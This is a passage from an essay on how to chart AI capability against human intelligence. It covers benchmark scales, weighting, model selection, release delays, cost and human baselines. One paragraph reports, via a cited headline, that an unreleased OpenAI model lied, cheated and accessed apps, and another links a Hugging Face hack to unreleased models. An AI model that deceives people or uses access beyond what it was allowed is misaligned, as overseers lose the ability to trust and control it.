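Lewis says that choosing between reasonable curves makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. A more serious objection is that the formula gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all share that shape. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

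People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark magnifies smaller differences than the last, raw scores could keep rising as fast as before even if AI progress slows. The item response model can detect the slowdown, but only under the assumption of a shared curve.

A comparison of three OpenAI models suggests that steps on the scale do not match people's sense of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the statistical model's assumptions set the intervals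 and nothing guaranteed that they would match impressions. A scale meant to be linear in impressiveness should pass tests like this one, but the sparse data make this result only weak evidence against Epoch AI's position.

### From measurements to capability

Lewis's general argument applies to every axis in use. Inferring capability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to what the test measures, and then from that to what people care about. A rough relationship at each step is enough to support a claim about order. If one student outscores another on a maths test, that student is probably better at maths. But to say how much better, both relationships have to be almost as reliable as a law of physics. A student who scores 6 out of 10 is not necessarily 50% better at maths than a classmate who scores 4. The second step can fail even when the measurement is perfect. Running speed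 is on a ratio scale and faster runners tend to be better footballers, but running twice as fast does not make someone twice as good at football.

The clearest example is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Equal increases in the time horizon are not equal increases in capability, although it looks like the best candidate for a true axis because minutes are on a ratio scale. If they were, the 426-minute increase from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to its successor, Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

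Lewis acknowledges that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that estimates this high are very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the update was only 40% as large as everything before it. But the odd result does not depend on these two models, because on any line that doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

Lewis argues that usefulness has not closely followed time horizons. Time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while studies by the evaluation group METR found that AI changed software engineers' productivity by somewhere between −20% and +20%. This is a good reason not to treat time horizons as a measure of economic value. It counts against the argument that, because employers pay for labour by the hour, a system that can take on jobs more than twice as long may be more than twice as useful. The Opus example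 has little force against someone who defines "capability" as the length of job a system can do, because it relies on a common-sense meaning of the word. Such a person could accept the example's conclusion.

Taking logarithms removes the oddity. On a logarithmic scale the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to Opus 4.5. It also makes the time-horizon chart look much like the ECI chart. Ho and colleagues found that this formula converts capability on their original scale into time horizon fairly well:

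time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

In the data, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which by the formula means that the time horizon multiplied by 7.6 every year. The two charts show much the same progress on different axes, although it may look steady on the first and explosive on the second.

Equal distances on a logarithmic time axis can also represent unequal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI grows with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly grew between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian suggest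 that researchers who doubt the time scale could plot the ability estimate from an item response model instead.

Their model gives every task the same slope, which makes it a kind of *Rasch model*. A given gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, much as a gain in Elo rating does against every opponent. If the model fits, its scale has genuine intervals. But as Lewis points out, these are intervals in the odds of solving the test's tasks, and relating them to general capability requires a further step.

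Some curve shapes are still more believable than others. Lewis grants that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in, for example, ECI to the power of 250, and that people can often rank large gaps even when they cannot measure them. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly bigger. By the same reasoning, if the ECI line suddenly became ten times flatter, it would be hard to attribute the change to the scale. A smaller bend, such as the disputed acceleration of 2024, could more easily result from how the scale is built.

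Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary, because people at least care about money directly. But even a perfect ratio scale does not make a forecast reliable. A commenter under the essay noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### Scales based on what a task demands

A model's ECI score can also shift when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks, because the method estimates everything together. This is awkward for a long-running chart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes 18 scales that avoid this problem. They rate what each question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question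 is and how much work it involves.

The levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5+", for anything at 5 or above. A written description and three example questions define each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning with quantities.

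A language model applied these descriptions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then tested 15 language models and measured how each one's success rate fell as the demand on each scale rose. This gave each model a profile of 18 abilities that does not depend on which other systems took the test. The profile can also help explain failures. For example, if a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

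The scale for the amount of work accounts for a common way of making benchmarks harder, which is to put more work into each exercise. If a system gets 95% of simple additions right, it will pass only about 60% of exercises that require ten correct additions, even though the individual additions are no harder.

These scales have no built-in maximum, which removes one obstacle to seeing curve A, although a rating of "5+" does not distinguish between very hard tasks. Drawing a human line would still require testing people on the same questions. Written descriptions of the levels also cannot guarantee that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The scales are most useful for comparing one ability at a time, because identifying when the AI curve crosses the human line requires only that the levels be in order.

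Zhou and colleagues also found that different abilities improve for different reasons. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason step by step improved their logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, their understanding of other minds. The shape of a single AI line combining these abilities therefore depends on how each is weighted.

### When the order depends on the weights

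Suppose an AI system scores 90 on one ability and 20 on another, and a person scores 60 on both. If the first ability has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the AI leads when

90w + 20(1 − w) > 60,

which means that w must be more than 4/7, or about 57%. Two researchers who agree on every score can therefore disagree about whether AI has passed the person.

The ranking of two AI systems can also depend on how the problems are weighted. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives rough figures for two Gemini models on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, and the other solved about 60% and 5%. The first ranks higher only if the hardest tier gets more than 57% of the weight.

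Redrawing the scales also moves the threshold. If a researcher squares each score and divides by 100, the AI scores 81 and 4 and the person scores 36 on both. The order on each ability stays the same, but the AI now needs a weight of only about 42% on the first ability to lead. A crossing survives any redrawing of the scale for a single ability or for the total as a whole, but it may not survive if a researcher redraws the scales of the parts before adding them up.

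An index such as the ECI has weights too, even though nobody sets them by hand. They depend on which benchmarks exist and how well each separates the models. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions or answers. They also found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a benchmark that uses images, where Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore tend to favour Claude.

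Such differences are modest among language models, which resemble one another, and a single number summarises the models fairly well. The same is true of people and IQ. But Lewis expects a single number to work much less well if people take AI benchmarks or AI models take IQ tests. This is a problem for a chart that plots both lines, because the weights matter most when comparing AI with people.

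There is one case in which the weights do not matter. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the AI's lead over the person on each ability. Its overall lead is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. If the AI is ahead on every ability, the total is positive whatever the weights are. If the person is ahead on even one, a researcher who puts nearly all the weight there will find the person ahead overall. A crossing therefore holds under every weighting only if the AI scores higher on every ability on the list. Such a crossing also survives any redrawing of the separate scales, because it depends only on the order within each one.

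In practice, agreeing on a range of weights is often enough to decide who leads. Suppose the AI scores 90 and 45 on two abilities, the person scores 60 on both, and everyone accepts that the first ability deserves between 40% and 70% of the weight. Across that range, the AI's total rises steadily from 63 to 76.5 while the person's stays at 60, so the AI leads whichever weight is chosen.

Without such an agreement, AI crosses the human level only once it has done so on every ability on the list. GPT-5's zero for storing new memories on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues was enough to rule out a crossing. Adding an ability to the list can delay the crossing but never bring it forward. With a long enough list, people would not come out ahead of other animals either, since bats are much better at finding their way by echo.

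## Which AI system should stand for its year?

Liu and Shi would plot the AI system with the highest IQ each year. To apply that rule, researchers must decide which systems are eligible, from what date, and how much each answer may cost. Each decision can raise or lower the AI line, and some also change its slope.

### One general system or a specialist for each task

In 2014 Liu and Shi tested only search engines. From 2015 they planned to add Apple's Siri, IBM's Watson and RoboEarth, a system through which robots share knowledge. Leaving out Watson seems a less serious gap than its quiz show win three years earlier would suggest. General knowledge, Watson's main strength, was worth only 6 of the 100 points on their scale. Google had already earned 4.5 of those, so Watson could have led it by at most 1.5 points in that category.

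A chart can represent specialized systems better by taking the best system for each task and combining the results. Scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, show roughly how much this adds. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, but it led on only three of the nine tests, and five other models led on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat it by 63% to 59% on scientific research tasks, which count for 15% of the index, and by 72% to 61% on physics problems, which count for 10%. Using Astra's results on those two tests raises the index score from 58 to 59.7, and using the best models' results on the other four would raise it a little more.

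However, no single system earned that combined score. Suppose one AI system scores 80 and 30 on two abilities, another scores 30 and 80, and a person scores 60 on both. The combined AI line is at 80 for both abilities, above the person, but each system averages only 55. It is fair to compare the combined line with a human line drawn the same way, using a different expert for each task. Comparing it with one person is fair only if someone, or some program, actually sends each task to the right model.

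The best general system also depends on the test. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest AI to be most valuable, and left out government and real estate. A chart of programming ability that used Astra to represent November would understate what AI could do.

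### Models on sale and models kept inside

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). People expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model therefore has no point on any public chart. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the October index, so its successor would have taken the lead by scoring two points higher.

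The gap between public and internal models seems to be wide. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, though these models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

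A chart of public models can therefore show a crossing well after it has happened. But outsiders cannot draw a line for internal models. Mills gives no test scores, and the sources are anonymous. Anyone can check a proof, but a company chooses which successes to announce, and one success gives little idea of how the model usually performs.

The word "public" also needs a definition. Some people in the industry want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for science, mathematics or business. Customers could then benefit from a model that independent testers cannot examine.

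The internal line matters more for questions of safety, because a chart that dates models by their release would place the danger too late. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

### Which date to plot

Liu and Shi defined a system's AI IQ as its level at the moment of testing. That suited search engines, which companies update all the time. Language models come in numbered versions, so a chart can date each version by the end of training, the first use inside the company or the public release. If a model finishes training in November, reaches employees in December and is released to the public in February, the first two dates put it in one year and the third puts it in the next.

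If the delay between internal use and release never changes, the public line is the internal line moved to the right. The slope stays the same, and any crossing appears late by exactly the length of the delay. But if the delay changes, so does the slope. Let I(t) be the best internal score at time t and L(t) the delay. The best public score is then

P(t) = I(t − L(t)).

If the best internal score rises steadily by s points a year and the delay grows by r months every month, the public score rises by s(1 − r) points a year. For example, if s is 20 and the delay grows from three months to nine over one year, then r is 0.5 and the public score rises by only 10 points that year.

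If companies stop releasing stronger models, r is 1 and the public line is flat, however fast the internal models improve. If this happened while the public line was still below the human line, AI would seem to have stalled below human level. A plateau in public scores is therefore a reason to check whether companies have started holding models back. Conversely, when a company releases a backlog of stronger models, the public line becomes steeper than the internal one.

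The release date is the practical choice for most charts because it is usually the only date outsiders can verify. A chart about AI's effect on AI research needs the date of first internal use instead, since a company's researchers can benefit from a model long before customers do.

### Money, time and attempts

Many models have a setting for how much effort they put into each question. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index and costs $0.98 a task. At maximum effort, it scores 58 and costs $10.04 a task. If a chart-maker does not fix the setting, the score plotted for a year can shift by 23 points even when the model stays the same.

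The record score of 65 was even more expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task. From October to November, the top score rose by 7 points while the cost of achieving it rose by a factor of 2.6. For Opus 5.5, each doubling of cost added about 7 points on average. At that rate, a 2.6-fold increase in cost would add nearly 10 points, more than the whole gain. This probably overstates the effect of spending, since extra effort tends to help less near the top of the range, and Fable 5.2 may be expensive for other reasons. But a line of record scores clearly reflects higher spending as well as better models.

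The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 40% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or 1%. For a formal proof, 92% is a fair figure, because a computer can find the correct attempt. For a medical diagnosis, nobody may know which of the five answers is right, so 40% is a better guide. The people measured for the human line should get the same number of attempts and the same tools, such as the Python programming environment that Artificial Analysis provides for its physics problems.

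A *cost-limited line* plots the best score available within a fixed budget per task. How far it lags behind the frontier depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after AI first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

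Fable 5.2 scored 65 at a cost of about 13 times a $2 budget per task. If costs on this index fall at the average rate, the line for a $2 budget will reach 65 about a year after the frontier did. At the faster early rate, it would take about seven months.

Roodman and Bye's main example shows that a chart of scores alone can miss a large drop in cost. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. If these two models stood for 2025 and 2026, a chart of scores would be flat even though the cost had fallen by a factor of 725.

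However, estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and measured how they changed, both by following the same models over time and by adjusting for the quality of the models on offer. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. The table converts each rate into the 2026 price of something that cost $1.00 in 2025. The Roodman and Bye figure is their average rate since 2023, applied to one year.

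| What stays the same | Price in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $0.90 | Zhu |
| The estimated quality | $0.48 | Zhu |
| The benchmark score | $0.08 | Roodman and Bye |
| The level on the Artificial Analysis index | $0.03 | CatalystNeuro |

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason step by step use more tokens, the pieces of text that companies charge for. This is compatible with the steep falls in the table, because the price of reaching an old score can keep falling while customers who move to newer models pay as much per task as before.

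Zhu then removed the benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data. The model rankings hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated price trend changed by two thirds. Choosing the best model within a budget requires only a ranking and a price list, so it is much safer than estimating how fast AI is getting cheaper.

### Open-weight models and a worked example

Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. These open-weight models have an advantage for a yearly chart because researchers can retest old ones whenever the test changes, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. A trend line for open-weight models also shows what people can do with AI without any company supervising them.

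The open-weight line is usually lower, but how much lower depends on the test. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, and 12 points behind on version 5, introduced in October 2026. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* ("Index v5 goes live"), links the change to the move to private questions and the greater weight on practical tasks. Open models may have learned answers to the old public questions, or they may be worse at the new tasks. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so the total scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

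A gap measured in time is easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card at most a year behind the frontier. Researchers need only the dates when the leader and then the open model reached the same score, so the delay, like a past crossing, depends only on the order of the scores.

The index changes too often to compare 2025 and 2026 scores directly. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because it had become too easy for the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and replaced several more tests in version 5 the next month. Scores from late October and November 2026 all come from version 5 and are enough to compare three selection rules.

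| Candidates | Late October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model on sale | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | +7 |
| Models costing up to $1.50 a task | 55 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 57 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | +2 |
| Models with released weights | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | +14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 a task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol at about 15% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, or roughly $0.94. (A more expensive model on a lower effort setting might do slightly better within the same budget.)

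The open-weight line rises twice as fast as the line for all models and seven times as fast as the cost-limited one, but its jump comes from reclassifying an existing model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, already scored 46 in October, when customers could use it but not download it. 杨 reported that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November, so the table counts the model as open from that month. If the rule had counted models with promised weights, the line would have been flat at 46 across both months.

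A few weeks is much too short to establish a trend, and small changes on this index mean little. Artificial Analysis listed the same model, Opus 5.5, at 58 in October and 59 in November. Still, the example shows that the rule for choosing each year's system can by itself determine which trend line seems to rise fastest.

### How a release schedule changes the apparent pace

In a critique of the vertical axes on AI charts, Lewis imagines that every other company gives up while Anthropic holds one much stronger model, "Claude Cthulhu". The vertical axis shows a model's place in the ranking of all models so far. If Anthropic releases only Cthulhu, on 1 January 2027, the line rises by one place after about six months without a release, and AI seems to be slowing down. If Anthropic instead releases 100 small upgrades on the way to Cthulhu, reaching the same model on the same day, the line rises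 by 100 places in the same period, and AI seems to be taking off.

Plotting scores instead of ranks removes much of this effect, because both schedules end at the same height. But the yearly points still depend on whether a model is released before or after the year ends. Suppose the best public model scores 50 at the end of 2025 and 60 in late 2026, while a company has an unreleased model that scores 80, and nobody builds a better one in 2027. If the company releases it on 31 December 2026, progress seems to stop in 2027, because the yearly gains are 30 points and then zero. If it waits one more day, the pace seems to double, with gains of 10 points and then 20.

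A chart that marks every release on its actual date avoids this illusion, but it doesn't show how long a model was ready before its release. Frequent releases also give a company more chances at a lucky high score, which can raise a line of best scores even if the models are no better.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the scores could report a rise of 14 points for open models or no rise at all. To prevent this, the rule has to settle the candidates, the date, the budget and the test before anyone sees the results. One workable version would be:

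The yearly representative is the single system that scores highest among those any paying customer could use on 31 December. It gets one attempt at each task, with a spending limit of $5 per task and the same tools as the human test-takers. The testers use one version of the test, and if they change it, they retest the previous representatives.

The rule should also cover unusual cases, such as a model that its developer announces but doesn't release, or withdraws before the end of the year. It should state whether the chart shows the best system from each year or the best up to that year.

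The right candidates depend on what the chart is for:

| Candidates | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best single system on sale | Following the public frontier | Higher spending can look like better AI |
| Best specialist for each task | Finding the tasks on which any AI beats people | No one system may have all the abilities |
| Best internal system | Judging risks and effects on AI research inside companies | Outsiders rarely have the scores |
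| Best system within a budget | Judging when AI can compete with paid workers | Companies can sell below cost |
| Best system with released weights | Retesting old systems and studying use without company oversight | A few companies decide what to publish |

The best single public system is the most practical choice for Liu and Shi's question of whether AI will pass people, because other researchers can check its score. The date it passes people is the latest plausible date for AI in general, since a stronger internal model may have passed them earlier. Achievements such as the Riemann proof can go on the same chart as separate marks, with no trend line until companies publish enough scores to draw one.

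## Which people should stand for humanity, and does their level change?

Liu and Shi's rule calls for the highest-IQ human of each year, although the people they actually tested were ordinary children and 18-year-olds. Other researchers have used crowdworkers, PhD holders, their own colleagues or a sample of the whole population. These groups suit different questions:

| Human representative | Question the comparison answers |
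|---|---|
| Average person | Can AI do what most people can do? |
| Trained professional | Could AI do work that an employer now pays someone to do? |
| Champion | Has AI gone beyond the best that any person can do? |
| Team | Can AI match the pooled knowledge or judgment of several people? |
| Person with tools | Would AI improve on the way people really work? |

A professional's level can be harder to reach than a benchmark suggests. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is only one employer, and probably a demanding one.

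### One test, several verdicts

GPQA, the set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has unusually good data on more than one human group. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field. They also tested skilled non-experts from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

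| Test-taker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Skilled non-experts with the web | 34% |
| Best system using GPT-4 | 39% |
| Experts in the field | 65% |
| Experts, leaving out clear mistakes they later recognised | 74% |

GPT-4 scored 5 points above the non-experts and 26 points below the experts. The expert level is itself uncertain, because there are two ways of counting it, and a model that scored 70% would fall between the two results.

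The expert score also combines different people's results, because biologists answered the biology questions and physicists the physics questions, and no one in the study took the whole test as GPT-4 did. If the three fields had equal numbers of questions, a biologist who scored 65% on biology and 34% on the rest would average about 44% on the whole test, only 5 points ahead of GPT-4.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, against 70% for experts with PhDs. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the AI line crossed the non-expert line about 18 months before it crossed the expert line. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. The test's designers also paid writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so part of that delay comes from the test's design.

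### What goes into a human score

Few benchmarks describe their human groups this well. By 2023, AI systems had beaten the published human scores on several language tests, and some researchers were calling them superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where those human scores came from. The AI systems it discusses are long out of date, but the same flaws in human scores can spoil a comparison with any model.

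Their main example is SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English-language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them, but on most tasks people had answered only a small part of the test. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, the systems answered all 3,245 questions and people answered 100. People scored 89% and one of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to which questions people were given.

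The "human" in SuperGLUE also changes from task to task. For BoolQ and five other tasks, the researchers trained crowdworkers, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker in training, and took the majority answer of five. The human score for these tasks therefore comes from small groups drawn from the better half of workers. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score is 80%, the average of individual scores.

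Voting can make a large difference. If each person is right with probability p and people make mistakes independently, the majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p at 80%, this comes to 94%. An AI system that scored 90% would beat the typical individual but lose to a panel of five such individuals.

Real people often make the same mistakes, or disagree with the answer key for the same reasons. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six examples from WiC. The majority matched the official answer on only three, and individual votes matched it 52% of the time, so taking the majority vote did not improve agreement. In one example, the official answer is that "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who voted on it disagreed.

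Six examples are too few to correct the human score for WiC, but they suggest that machines have an advantage. A system trained on similar examples can learn the habits, good and bad, of whoever wrote the answers, whereas people who have seen only a few instructions can't learn those habits and lose points when they reasonably disagree with the answers.

Motivation is another problem. Crowdworkers on one SuperGLUE reading task earned $3.60 an hour on average, while those on six other tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap between people and machines. They concluded that nobody had good evidence either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. They recommend that researchers train and pay people properly and publish each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the human score for the best person, the average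 person or a panel.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) turned advice of this kind into a checklist in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. The checklist covers steps from recruitment to the publication of data, and they used it to review 115 human baselines. They do not expect every study to meet every item, since testing people is expensive, but they want researchers to state which items they did not meet.

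Reporting on human tests is still patchy. Besides the missing time limits, the *HumanVQA* audit found only one image-reading benchmark whose report gave the screen resolution, although a person can easily miss a small detail on a poor screen. AI companies' safety reports have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies say how they recruited the people they tested, or explain why they tested nobody. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three company reports from spring 2025 against that standard. The reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

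### A sample of ordinary adults

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more careful human line. They divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social understanding, and would give people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and tools. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The paper illustrates the method with made-up AI systems and human scores, and the team was still developing the tests in March 2026.

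Each AI system receives a percentile on each ability, which is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. This improves on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets the human level at 100% by definition. Readers can also choose their own representative, such as the 50th percentile for the average person or the 99th for exceptional people.

Burnell and colleagues considered a stricter standard, the best person in the sample, which is what Liu and Shi's rule requires. They prefer the 99th percentile because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human talent.

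One of their benchmarks is a system that scores above the human median on all ten abilities. Few people would meet this standard, even though each threshold is only the median. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Mental abilities are correlated, which raises the share. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, it is one in eleven. An AI system could therefore beat most people at most of these abilities for years before it met the standard.

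The education requirement could distort a chart that runs for decades. Suppose half of all adults finish secondary school and average 80 on some test. A generation later three quarters finish, and the additional quarter averages 65. The human line falls from 80 to 75 although nobody has become less able. To avoid this, researchers could sample all adults and report results separately for each level of education.

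### Has human intelligence been rising?

Curve B, on which human intelligence rises slowly, had good support for most of the twentieth century. Average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next in many countries, a trend called the *Flynn effect* after researcher James Flynn. Test makers regularly reset the average to 100, so the rise appears only when researchers compare people's results on the same version of a test. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated a gain of 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013.

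The trend has since reversed in some countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian military test scores in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*. Scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. They found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers, which rules out the theory that scores fell simply because families with lower scores were having more children. This suggests something in the men's surroundings had changed.

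The latest school results are worse. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and mathematics scores by 22, according to the OECD (2026). The researchers equate 20 points with roughly a year of learning. Outside the OECD, reading scores fell by 16 points and mathematics scores by 8.

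Schleicher, the OECD's education director, reports in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the average science score fell by 7 points over the decade in OECD countries and held steady elsewhere. The OECD averages for all three subjects are now the lowest on record.

PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so a fall of 28 points is equivalent to about 4 IQ points. This is somewhat larger than a typical decade's gain from the Flynn effect, although reading tests and IQ tests measure different things.

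Adults have not done much better. The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark.

As with AI, the human trend depends on who represents the group. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives the changes in average scores since 2022 for students from richer and poorer backgrounds:

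| Students in OECD countries | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −14 | −9 |
| Advantaged | −8 | −20 | −14 |
| Disadvantaged | Stable | −4 | No clear change |

Schleicher notes that the highest achievers' science scores have stayed largely stable, while low achievers are often doing worse than 20 years ago. The human line on a chart would therefore be flat if it followed the best students and falling if it followed weaker ones. Where students live matters even more. Students in Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang averaged 597 in science, against an OECD average of 482, a gap about 16 times the OECD's change in science over the decade.

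Curve B is therefore a reasonable description of IQ scores in the twentieth century, and a poor one of recent test scores in rich countries. This makes little difference to the date of a crossing if AI is improving quickly. When both lines are straight,

years until the crossing = gap ÷ (AI gain per year − human gain per year).

Suppose AI is 30 points behind people and gains 10 points a year. If people gain 0.3 points a year, AI catches up in 3.09 years, and if they lose 0.3 points a year, it catches up in 2.91. The difference is about two months, compared with the 18 months that separated the non-experts from the experts on GPQA.

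The direction of the human line matters much more for curve C, on which AI keeps approaching the human level without reaching it. If the human line is flat instead of rising, AI on curve C levels off. If the human line keeps falling, it will eventually cross below the AI line even if AI has stopped improving.

### When scores change and ability does not

Flynn doubted that the gains in IQ scores were equal gains in intelligence. The average score of young Dutch men rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Adding 20 points to everyone's score raises the share of people above 130, a common cut-off for giftedness, from about 2% to 25%. Flynn argued that a real change of that size would have produced an obvious cultural renaissance.

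The Dutch test came from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain that John Raven wanted the puzzles to work like a ruler for general intelligence. They get steadily harder, so a person who fails one is unlikely to solve those after it.

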